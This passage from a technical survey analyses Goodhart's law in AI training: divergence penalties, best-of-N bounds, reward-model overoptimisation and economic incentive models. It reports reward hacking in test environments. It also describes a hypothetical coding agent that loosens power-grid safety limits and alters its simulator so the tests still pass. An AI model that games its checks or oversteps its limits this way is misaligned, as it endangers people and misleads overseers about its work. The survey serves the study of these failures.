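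Developers commonly penalise the KL divergence between the policies' action probabilities instead. For a language model that gives one answer to each question, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. In longer tasks, small changes in action probabilities can add up. In the paper's example, the base policy occasionally moves from a good state to a bad one and can't return. Doubling the small probability of that move hardly changes the action probabilities, but in the limit of long horizons it cuts the good state's share of the time spent in the two states from a half to a third. The paper uses this example to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.

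They tested the penalties in five environments, and training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five. In the traffic simulator, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The glucose controller's proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, and the proxy for pandemic policy left out political costs. A gridworld robot got credit for standing in a sprinkler, which made every tomato plant appear to be watered. The language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward.

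| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
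| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These are median true rewards over five runs. The χ² penalty beat the usual KL penalty in all five environments, by a lot in glucose control and the gridworld and by very little for the language model. The results are stronger evidence for comparing occupancy measures than for choosing χ² over KL. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result (−10.24).

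For each penalty, the table uses the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, so the experiments show that good settings exist but not how to find them. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but it depends on r, which someone would have to estimate by grading the base policy's behaviour.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case for a given policy. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy against the least favourable one. Write g for the policy's average standardised proxy reward, E_π[Ẑ]. One can split both w − 1 and the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The parts that follow the proxy contribute exactly r · g, so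 Cauchy–Schwarz is needed only for the rest:

E_π[Z] ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the running example the limit improves from −2.48 to −2.35. This bound and the earlier one are positive in exactly the same cases, when g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), so the new bound can guarantee a larger improvement but can't certify any additional policies.

The two training objectives still differ, so they can lead to different policies. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in all their environments, as expected from a method trained for the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases and shows which features the policy is vulnerable to. In both versions, the worst-case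 reward has no lower limit in states that the base policy never visits.

### Robots that search against a learned score

Bakshi and Bose (2026) apply the chi-squared bound to robots that plan by sampling in *Goodhart in the Planner*. At each step, the robot takes a plan from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations and makes 256 noisy variants of it. A reward model trained on preference labels scores the variants. The robot then averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and executes the first action of the result. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the weights favour high scores more strongly, which increases the optimisation pressure on the reward model's score.

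Their Lemma 1 is the chi-squared bound, with the 256 variants as the base policy. Their Theorem 1 gives the weights with the best guarantee when the designer knows only that the error's standard deviation across those variants is at most σ. For any weights, the true gain is at least the rise in score minus σ√χ².

If σ is as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no weights guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search. Otherwise the best weights are

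w = max(0, (Ĵ − c)/λ)

where c makes the weights average 1, and the temperature λ satisfies λ√χ² = σ. The weights rise in a straight line with the score because the penalty for adding weight to a plan grows in proportion to w − 1. At the optimum, this marginal penalty has to match the marginal gain in score for every plan that gets any weight.

For the scores in the running example, the best weights are zero for the bottom 65% of answers and, for the rest, proportional to how far the score exceeds the cut-off. They guarantee a true gain of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for best-of-9. Choosing better weights therefore adds almost nothing to choosing the right number of samples, at least when scores are normal.

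In a single decision like this one, a positive guarantee exists whenever the score and the true value are positively correlated across the candidates. This is consistent with the environments in which Laidlaw and colleagues found no guarantee, because the correlation there was across states the policy couldn't choose between.

Harder search against the learned score usually hurt. In a simulated running task with crowd-sourced labels, the true return fell from 480 with gentle search to 262 with hard search, while the return from planning with the true reward rose from 884 to 980. In a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, the imitation policy alone succeeded in all 10 runs. With a scorer trained on 300 pairs of clips labelled by one author, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below. In a window-opening task, however, search helped at every number of labels.

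The drawer scorer agreed with 97% of held-out human labels. Bakshi and Bose trace its failure to 55 of the 300 pairs, where the labeller could not tell the two options apart. The planner depends on these close comparisons because it has to choose between many similar plans. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, still in the correct order.

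More generally, accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide to accuracy on the planner's proposals. A drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the proposals. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of 0.08 on individual steps in the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. The bound depends on the error's spread on the proposals, so a designer has to measure it there.

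The rule from Theorem 1 didn't lose at any of 2,042 states when Bakshi and Bose gave it the true spread of the error. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but its worst loss in a single state was between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that makes many decisions in a row has many chances to meet such a state.

In practice, the spread must be estimated. Estimates based on disagreement among five scorers were too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead ranked the planner's proposals by true return within 100 pairs and checked how often the scorer agreed with the ranking. With this calibration, the robot completed the drawer and plate-sliding tasks in every run. With the scorer trained on human labels, the rule correctly led to no search.

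The calibrated rule was the safest method tested, but on these tasks it still did worse than running the imitation policy directly, without planning. On the drawer task, with the scorer trained on synthetic labels, the rule scored 840 and the imitation policy scored 898. On plate-sliding, the scores were 959 and 1,111. The theorem guarantees an improvement only over the average noisy proposal, and adding the noise had already made the plans worse.

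A robot in use also has no access to true returns. When the author who labelled the training data ranked the 100 pairs instead, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. Using the other author's rankings, or correcting for the many ties, restored this to 10 of 10. The exact numbers are uncertain because all the tasks were simulated and most results come from 10 runs, but problems a labeller overlooks would matter on any robot.

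### Labels and coverage

For a reward model learned from preferences, the spread of the error depends partly on how many labels people provide. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved an estimation bound for this case in 2023, and Bakshi and Bose combine it with their theorem. The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose between two options according to the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference in reward. With n labelled pairs and probability at least 1 − δ, leaving out a constant and a small regularisation term,

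σₑ² ≤ C_q · (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)

C_q measures *coverage* by comparing how much the features vary among the planner's proposals with how much they varied between the options people labelled. If the proposals vary three times as far in some direction, C_q can be nine times as large, in which case the designer needs nine times as many labels for the same guarantee.

γ depends on how large rewards can get. 1/γ² is 16 when rewards are close to zero, but about 22,600 when an option's total reward can range from −5 to 5. Labels are less informative when one option is much better, because people nearly always prefer it and their choices don't show how much better it is. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what the number of labels depends on than for calculating it. In the experiments, search began to help on the drawer task at about 1,200 synthetic labels, but still hurt on plate-sliding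 at 2,000.

Coverage is an older idea from *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on a fixed set of past data. Researchers in that field have used *concentrability coefficients* since Rémi Munos's work in the early 2000s. In its simplest form, a concentrability coefficient is the largest density ratio between a new policy's behaviour and the behaviour in the data. The new policy's average absolute error is at most this coefficient times the average absolute error in the data. Taylor's cost bound is the same inequality with 1/q as the coefficient, and the constant K in Gleave and colleagues' regret bound plays the same role. Munos used the inequality to analyse how errors in estimated values affect a policy, whereas Taylor used it to design an agent.

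The largest ratio may be enormous because of a single rare outcome. One can replace it with the average ratio under the new policy, which equals 1 + χ²:

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(E_π₀[e²] · (1 + χ²))

Audrey Huang and colleagues used a bound of this type for language models in 2024. According to Bakshi and Bose, Huang's team showed that a χ² penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot, and Lemma 1 tightens the team's bound. It is tighter mainly when the policy has barely moved. When χ² is zero, the formula above still allows an average error of √(E_π₀[e²]), while Lemma 1 allows no gap. For best-of-256 in the running example, the formula gives 5.66 and Lemma 1 gives 5.64.

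In 2025 Huang and colleagues studied best-of-N and proposed choosing answers so that their distribution stays close to the base policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, credit this method with strong guarantees but call it too conservative in practice, because it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Adam Block is an author of both papers.

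Their alternative estimates the uncertainty of each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract the network's prediction error on each answer from that answer's score. They prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this beats plain best-of-N by a margin that grows at least in proportion to √(log N).

They tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1%. On the harder BigBench-Hard questions, plain best-of-N fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the penalty raised the final figure to 11.0%. But choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model, gave 22.1%. The reward model therefore lowered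 accuracy on those questions, and much of the penalty's improvement may come simply from preferring typical answers.

Designers can also improve coverage by labelling data from the optimiser's own search. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner search against it, and labelled 250 pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 for a scorer trained on 500 ordinary pairs. When they added a penalty for disagreement among five scorers, hard search reached 975, about the same as with 2,000 ordinary pairs and better than the imitation policy's 898.

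## Bounds from KL divergence and from information

People who train language models usually measure distance from the base policy by KL divergence, the average of ln w under the optimised policy, in nats. They rarely track chi-squared divergence. Bounding the gap in terms of KL requires assuming more about the error than its standard deviation, but the resulting bound for the 256 answers is much tighter.

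The assumption is that the error is *sub-Gaussian* with width σ under the base policy, which means that for every number λ

E_π₀[exp(λ(e − ē))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

A normal error with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. The other ingredient is a formula that the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan developed in the 1970s while studying the probabilities of rare events. The bound needs only half of the formula, which follows from the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

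λ · E_π[e − ē] − KL = E_π[ln(exp(λ(e − ē))/w)] ≤ ln E_π[exp(λ(e − ē))/w] ≤ ln E_π₀[exp(λ(e − ē))]

The last step holds because dividing by w turns an average under π back into an average under π₀. By the sub-Gaussian assumption, the right-hand side is at most λ²σ²/2. Since E_π[e − ē] is the gap, any positive λ gives

gap ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

Choosing λ = √(2 · KL)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

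gap ≤ σ√(2 · KL)

For best-of-N with continuous scores, an answer that outscores a fraction u of all answers has w = N · uᴺ⁻¹. Among winners ln u averages −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

OpenAI explains that best-of-N roughly picks from the top 1/N of answers, which would give a KL divergence of ln N. The exact figure is slightly lower, and for 256 answers it is 4.55 nats. With σ = 0.5, the gap between the score and the true value is at most 1.51. The score rises by 3.16, so the true value must rise by at least 1.65.

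This bound is close to the best possible, because a proxy that always picked the answer with the largest of the 256 normal errors would produce an average gap of 1.41.

### What the stronger assumption buys

The chi-squared bound of 5.64 covers a worst case in which the highest-scoring answers have errors of about 11 points. Assuming a sub-Gaussian error of width 0.5 rules out this case, because such an error reaches 11 points with probability at most e⁻²⁴².

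The KL bound also grows much more slowly than the chi-squared bound, at about the same rate as the highest of N normal scores. The guaranteed gain therefore keeps rising with N, reaching about 2.5 at 60,000 draws, whereas the chi-squared guarantee disappears after about 50.

The width is harder to estimate than the standard deviation. The earlier reward model, for example, is exactly right except about one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 20 points. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 4.7. For best-of-256, the KL bound is 14 and the chi-squared bound is 2.3, while the actual gap is about 0.5. A graded batch would probably not include the overrated answer, so it would provide no evidence of this width.

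### Curves fitted to experiments

Gao and colleagues had already used the square root of KL as the horizontal axis for their experimental results on reward models. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They optimised against the proxies using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

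Writing d for √KL and R for the change in gold score, they fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants estimated for each proxy. Under the best-of-N curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the curve for reinforcement learning, it takes about 2.7 times the peak distance to lose the whole gain. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably doesn't hold there.

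They chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well. Both of its constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could also use it to predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped, but the constants didn't follow a clear pattern as the amount of data changed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* lists this as a limitation of the work. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution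 that this result may depend on their training settings.

These curves are fitted to one set of experiments. The KL bound holds for any optimiser, but it doesn't predict a downturn or supply α or β. If the gold score is itself sub-Gaussian under the base policy, the same argument shows that it can't fall by more than a constant times d. The fitted best-of-N curve falls in proportion to d² at large d, so in that case it must fail somewhere beyond the range of the experiments. Heavier tails, such as exponential ones, add a term proportional to KL to the bound, which would allow a decline proportional to d².

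*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4, another language model, to judge which answers were better. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, did about as well. The data therefore don't distinguish the reinforcement learning curve from the quadratic in d. Both papers also use another model in place of the true objective.

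### Guarantees for aligned language models

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) connected the experiments to the theory. If the reward that a developer optimises is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, the KL bound applies to that reward as well as to the error, so the reward's average can't rise by more than its width times √(2 · KL). In the running example, the score has a width of 1.118, so its average can rise by at most 3.37 at 4.55 nats. Best-of-256 raises it by 3.16.

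The limit depends only on the tails of the reward under the base policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. The most reward for a given KL comes from multiplying each answer's probability by exp(Ĵ/β), up to a constant, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With normal scores, this *exponential tilt* reaches the limit exactly. In the example, it raises the true value by 2.70, compared with 2.53 for best-of-256.

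In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning nevertheless needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. The ideal KL-penalised policy does at least as well as best-of-N, so the extra KL must come from the training method rather than the penalised objective. Gao and colleagues note that a change to the policy can add KL without affecting either reward.

Mroueh also shows that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had treated as the exact KL for best-of-N, is only an upper bound when scores can tie. Suppose a scorer only passes or fails answers, and half of them pass. Best-of-256 then makes the passing answers about twice as likely, so the KL is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.55. Ahmad Beirami and colleagues had already proved the upper bound for finite sets of answers with no ties. Mroueh's proof covers ties and infinite sets by comparing the highest score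 with the largest of N exponential random variables. The same method gives bounds for other divergences, including the chi-squared formula in the previous section.

Two of Mroueh's claims are too strong. Mroueh says that experiments found the proxy reward rising like √KL, but Gao and colleagues say that such a fit "did not work well" for best-of-N, although the proxy score did seem to grow roughly that way eventually. Mroueh also says that the √KL limit can't be reached once the tails of the optimised policy are also known, and likens this to Goodhart's law. But a normally distributed score reaches the limit when its whole distribution shifts upwards, even though its tails are known exactly. In any case, Goodhart's law concerns a true value that falls behind the proxy, not a proxy score that stays below its limit.

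Mroueh also extends the bounds from proxy to gold rewards by subtracting a term for the proxy's overestimates and approximation errors. This term plays the same role as the gap.

### A small divergence with an unlimited gain

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a quantity is instead heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any chosen level and any chosen KL limit, some other distribution raises the quantity's average above that level while keeping the KL divergence below that limit.

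For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy makes errors above 10,000 occur once in a thousand answers instead of once in a trillion, and otherwise behaves as before. Those errors average 15,000, so the average error rises by about 15. But the KL is about 0.02, because ln w is large for only one answer in a thousand. If the error were sub-Gaussian with width 0.5, a KL of 0.02 would limit the gap to 0.1.

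The proof repeats this step with ever higher thresholds. Outcomes above t get a total probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL is roughly

(c/t) · ln(c/(t · P(e > t)))

For a heavy-tailed error, −ln P(e > t) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail, −ln P(e > t) grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence levels off instead.

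Theorem 2 shows the opposite for light-tailed errors. A fixed limit on the KL divergence also limits the average error, which approaches its value under the base policy as the KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues sketch a proof by finding the distribution with the least KL for a given average. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives the result more directly, since a light-tailed error has a finite E_π₀[exp(λ(e − ē))] for some positive λ.

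Theorem 3 applies Theorem 1 to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token is added to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some rule for choosing tokens, so a policy with a huge reward and a tiny KL also exists for language models. If the true value is light-tailed, Theorem 2 implies that it barely changes at such a small KL, even though the proxy can improve without limit. This result does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

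These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. With heavy-tailed rewards, the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty has no maximum, so the result depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues think KL is more likely to grow along with reward than to go to zero. They are more worried about training that caps KL or adjusts the penalty to reach a target KL. A developer can prevent the problem by limiting the reward, but that can distort the goal if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as for a stock-trading agent whose rare large losses matter.

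A chi-squared penalty would be large for the policy in the example, whose χ² is about a million. KL stays small because it takes the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared squares the ratio. If the error has finite variance, the chi-squared bound limits the gap even when the tails are heavy.

Theorem 4 covers the case where the true value and the error are both light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit. As the penalty β goes to zero, the average true value of the best policy grows without limit. The theorem's statement omits the assumption that the true value and the error are independent, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that the theorem needs it. Without independence, the error could equal −2J, where J is the true value. The proxy would then be −J, and optimising it would drive the true value down.

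The printed proof also appears to assume its conclusion in the last step. With independence there is a much shorter argument. The exponential tilt multiplies each answer's probability by

exp(Ĵ/β) = exp(J/β) · exp(e/β)

and the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of J. The average true value is therefore what it would be if the developer had optimised J itself with the same β, so it grows without limit as β shrinks. This argument needs tails lighter than any exponential. An exponential error counts as light-tailed in the paper, but if its standard deviation is 0.5, no optimal policy exists once β falls below 0.5.

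### Older uses of the same inequality

The oldest precedent is *Pinsker's inequality*, a version of which the information theorist Mark Pinsker published in the 1960s. In its modern form, it bounds the total variation distance between two distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, by √(KL/2). If the error always lies between −M and M, the gap is at most 2M times that distance, and therefore at most M√(2 · KL). The sub-Gaussian bound includes this as a special case, because an error within those limits has a width of at most M.

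Statisticians came closer to Goodhart's law while studying *adaptive data analysis*, in which someone looks at the data before deciding what to report. Daniel Russo and James Zou asked how misleading the reported result could be in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015). Suppose an analyst has several estimates φᵢ of true quantities μᵢ, each with a sub-Gaussian error of width σ, and uses some rule T to choose which one to report. Then

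|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 · I(T; φ))

where I(T; φ) is the *mutual information* between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The bound follows from applying the KL bound to each estimate. Learning that the analyst chose estimate i changes the probable values of φᵢ, and the KL of that change limits how far its average can move. Averaging over the possible choices gives the formula.

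This result already limits how overrated a selected answer can be. In this case, the estimates are the errors of the 256 answers, and the true quantity for each is the average error ē. The choice among 256 answers carries at most ln 256 nats of information about the errors, so the winner's average error exceeds ē by at most 0.5 × √(2 ln 256), or 1.67. The KL bound gives 1.51 for best-of-256 because it uses the exact change in distribution. Apart from that refinement, the older result fully covers best-of-N selection on a noisy score, and it doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

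The mutual information also explains why good proxies do better than the worst case. If a proxy's choice depends mainly on the true values, the choice reveals little about the errors, and the bound is lower. The bound is zero if the choice doesn't depend on the errors.

Statisticians also noticed the problem with heavy tails early. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) argues that many real measurements, such as those in online shopping, have tails too heavy for Russo and Zou's theorem, and it replaces mutual information with measures of dependence suited to such tails. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point about KL eight years later, although their construction of a policy with a huge reward and a tiny KL is more specific. In related work on statistical tests, *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016)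 substantially improved Russo and Zou's method for correcting p-values.

Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky applied the idea to machine learning in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). In their setting the selected item is a trained model, and the proxy is its average loss on n training examples. If each example's loss has width σ, the expected difference between that average and the model's loss on new examples is at most

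√(2σ² · I/n)

where I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model. For a reward model, this would limit how much it overfits its preference data. Like the uniform bound in learning theory, it doesn't cover the answers that later optimisation produces.

Economists used the same mathematics for decisions under an uncertain model. In Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on robust control, developed from around 2000, a policymaker has a reference model of the economy but doubts it. The policymaker prepares for the worst model within some KL divergence of the reference, or replaces that limit with a penalty proportional to the KL. The worst model is an exponential tilt of the reference, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives its expected loss. Replacing the loss with a proxy's error gives the largest gap at a given KL. The change of distribution comes from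 a mistaken model in Hansen and Sargent's work and from an optimiser in Goodhart's law.

### The verifier–Goodharting floor

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, apply Pinsker's inequality to AI agents that get their reward from an imperfect *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether a task succeeded. They compare the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier, V, with the true distribution, V*. If the KL divergence between them is at most ε, and rewards lie between −C and C, then

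|E_V[R] − E_V*[R]| ≤ C√(2ε)

They call this the "Verifier–Goodharting Floor" and say the key step comes from Pinsker's inequality. With rewards between −1 and 1, an ε of 0.02 limits the discrepancy to 0.2, and halving that limit requires dividing ε by four.

Here ε measures the verifier's mistakes, not distance from a base policy. Optimisation pressure doesn't appear in the formula because the assumption must hold for whatever policy training produces. If training leads the policy to tasks that the verifier misjudges, ε grows, and a value measured beforehand no longer applies. The result is an upper bound on a discrepancy, so it doesn't show that any discrepancy is unavoidable, although Ding and Wang describe it as a ceiling on what further training can achieve.

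*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) also draws on adaptive data analysis, but its guarantee is a version of the 2ε bound for uniform error.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely optimise it. Their theory covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

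They define a catastrophe as an average true reward below some safety threshold V†, which is bounded using two values. The first is the *contemporary value*, V₀, the best average true reward from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. An agent with such a policy will usually do nothing much. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The second is the *primordial value*, V̄, the best average true reward from an agent that understands the world perfectly but optimises an arbitrary reward. They expect V̄ to be far lower than V₀, because such an agent may rearrange everything to suit its arbitrary reward. The threshold V† must lie between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the arbitrary case.

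In one of their examples, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent probably couldn't get such changes accepted.

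Theorem 1 says that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must share at least this much information with the true reward:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

D(a, b) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities a and b. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could produce it on purpose, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

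The proof resembles Russo and Zou's, with the true reward in place of the noise. If the proxy contained no information about the true reward, optimising it would give an average of V̄. Raising that average to V† takes a certain amount of information for each choice the agent may face. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank about 1/p different sets of outcomes correctly.

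Suppose that V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most 1 bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and a reward model that starts from a trained language model also draws on a far larger body of human writing, some of which reveals what people value.

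Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total for the coding agent by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the proxy needs millions or billions of such outcomes. But by their own analysis, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify a safe one, however much data that outcome contains. Identifying one would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. That may be true if nearly all possible outcomes are random noise, but it is an assumption about the world that the theorem doesn't prove.

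The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Real preferences are not independent, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Theorem 2 therefore groups outcomes into known categories, where all outcomes in a category have the same reward, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly changes p if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The argument is weaker for broad categories, because a category such as "the grid keeps running and its safety limits stay as they are" may be attainable in almost every environment. If p is close to 1, the lower limit in the example falls to about 4 bits.

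The result also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes is unrelated to the true reward, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by asking questions and updating its objective as it acts, but they leave the conditions for this to future work.

Their last theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns agents with limited capability. They start from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and weight each policy by exp(λ · proxy value), so a small λ represents weak optimisation. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

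The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Under any exponential tilt, the average true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true value and the proxy under the starting distribution. For this proxy, the covariance is positive on average, so a small enough tilt helps. In the 256-answer example, the covariance is 1, and a tilt of λ raises the average true value by exactly λ.

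Goldilocks' Law shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a designer's actual proxy could be negatively correlated with the true reward, and then even weak optimisation would do harm. The theorem also gives no minimum for the improvement, which may be tiny when the proxy contains few bits, and no way to find the right λ without measuring the true reward.

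## Economic models of measures that leave something out

Designers often know that their proxy is incomplete. For example, a school may test arithmetic but not curiosity because it has no good test of curiosity. Around 1990 economists began to model what happens when an employer (the *principal*) pays a worker (the *agent*) for only the part of a job that the employer can measure. In these models the proxy fails because the agent has limited effort and shifts it toward the work that is paid, even when the measure has no random error.

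### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking.

In the model, the agent chooses how much effort t to put into each task. This produces a benefit B(t) for the principal and costs the agent C(t). The agent's pay is a fixed amount plus α for each unit of measured performance. A risk-averse agent needs compensation for pay that depends on a noisy measure. The principal chooses α to maximise the benefit minus both the agent's cost and this compensation, knowing how the agent will respond.

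Suppose teachers divide their effort between basic skills (task 1), which the school tests, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which it can't test. If teachers would do some of both, the best pay rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own marginal cost rises. The denominator accounts for risk through r, the teacher's risk aversion, and σ², the noise in the test.

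The numerator accounts for the distortion by subtracting the value of the task 2 work that drilling displaces. Teachers are not paid for task 2, so they work on it only until further effort becomes unpleasant, where its marginal cost is zero. One more unit of drilling raises that marginal cost by C₁₂, and teachers bring it back to zero by cutting task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The school therefore gains B₁ and loses B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each unit of drilling displaces half a unit of task 2, a risk-neutral teacher should get 0.5 per unit of drilling instead of 1. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should be higher than 1.

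Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a more extreme case, a fixed wage with no incentive pay is best, even if the contractor is risk neutral. In this case, a building contractor doesn't mind working up to some total number of hours and can divide them freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care over details, which the homeowner can't. A job done without care is worth nothing. An hour of either takes the contractor the same effort, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all of the hours to punctuality.

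Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this explains why bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can monitor quality, and rare in home remodelling. They acknowledge that such bonuses may also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change the design halfway through. They also cite studies of electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent agents. These patterns fit the theory, but Holmstrom and Milgrom didn't set out to test it against rival explanations.

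The model also implies remedies other than weaker pay. The principal can give the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the remaining tasks to another with weak ones. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, propose choosing a different agent. If a company can measure profits better than social impact, it may do best to appoint a manager biased towards impact. It can then reward profits strongly without drawing the manager away from impact.

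The pay formula and the fixed-wage result give the best amount of pressure to apply to a proxy, which is sometimes none. Neither gives a limit on the loss from applying that pressure, so neither is a bound on Goodhart's law.

### Baker's cosine

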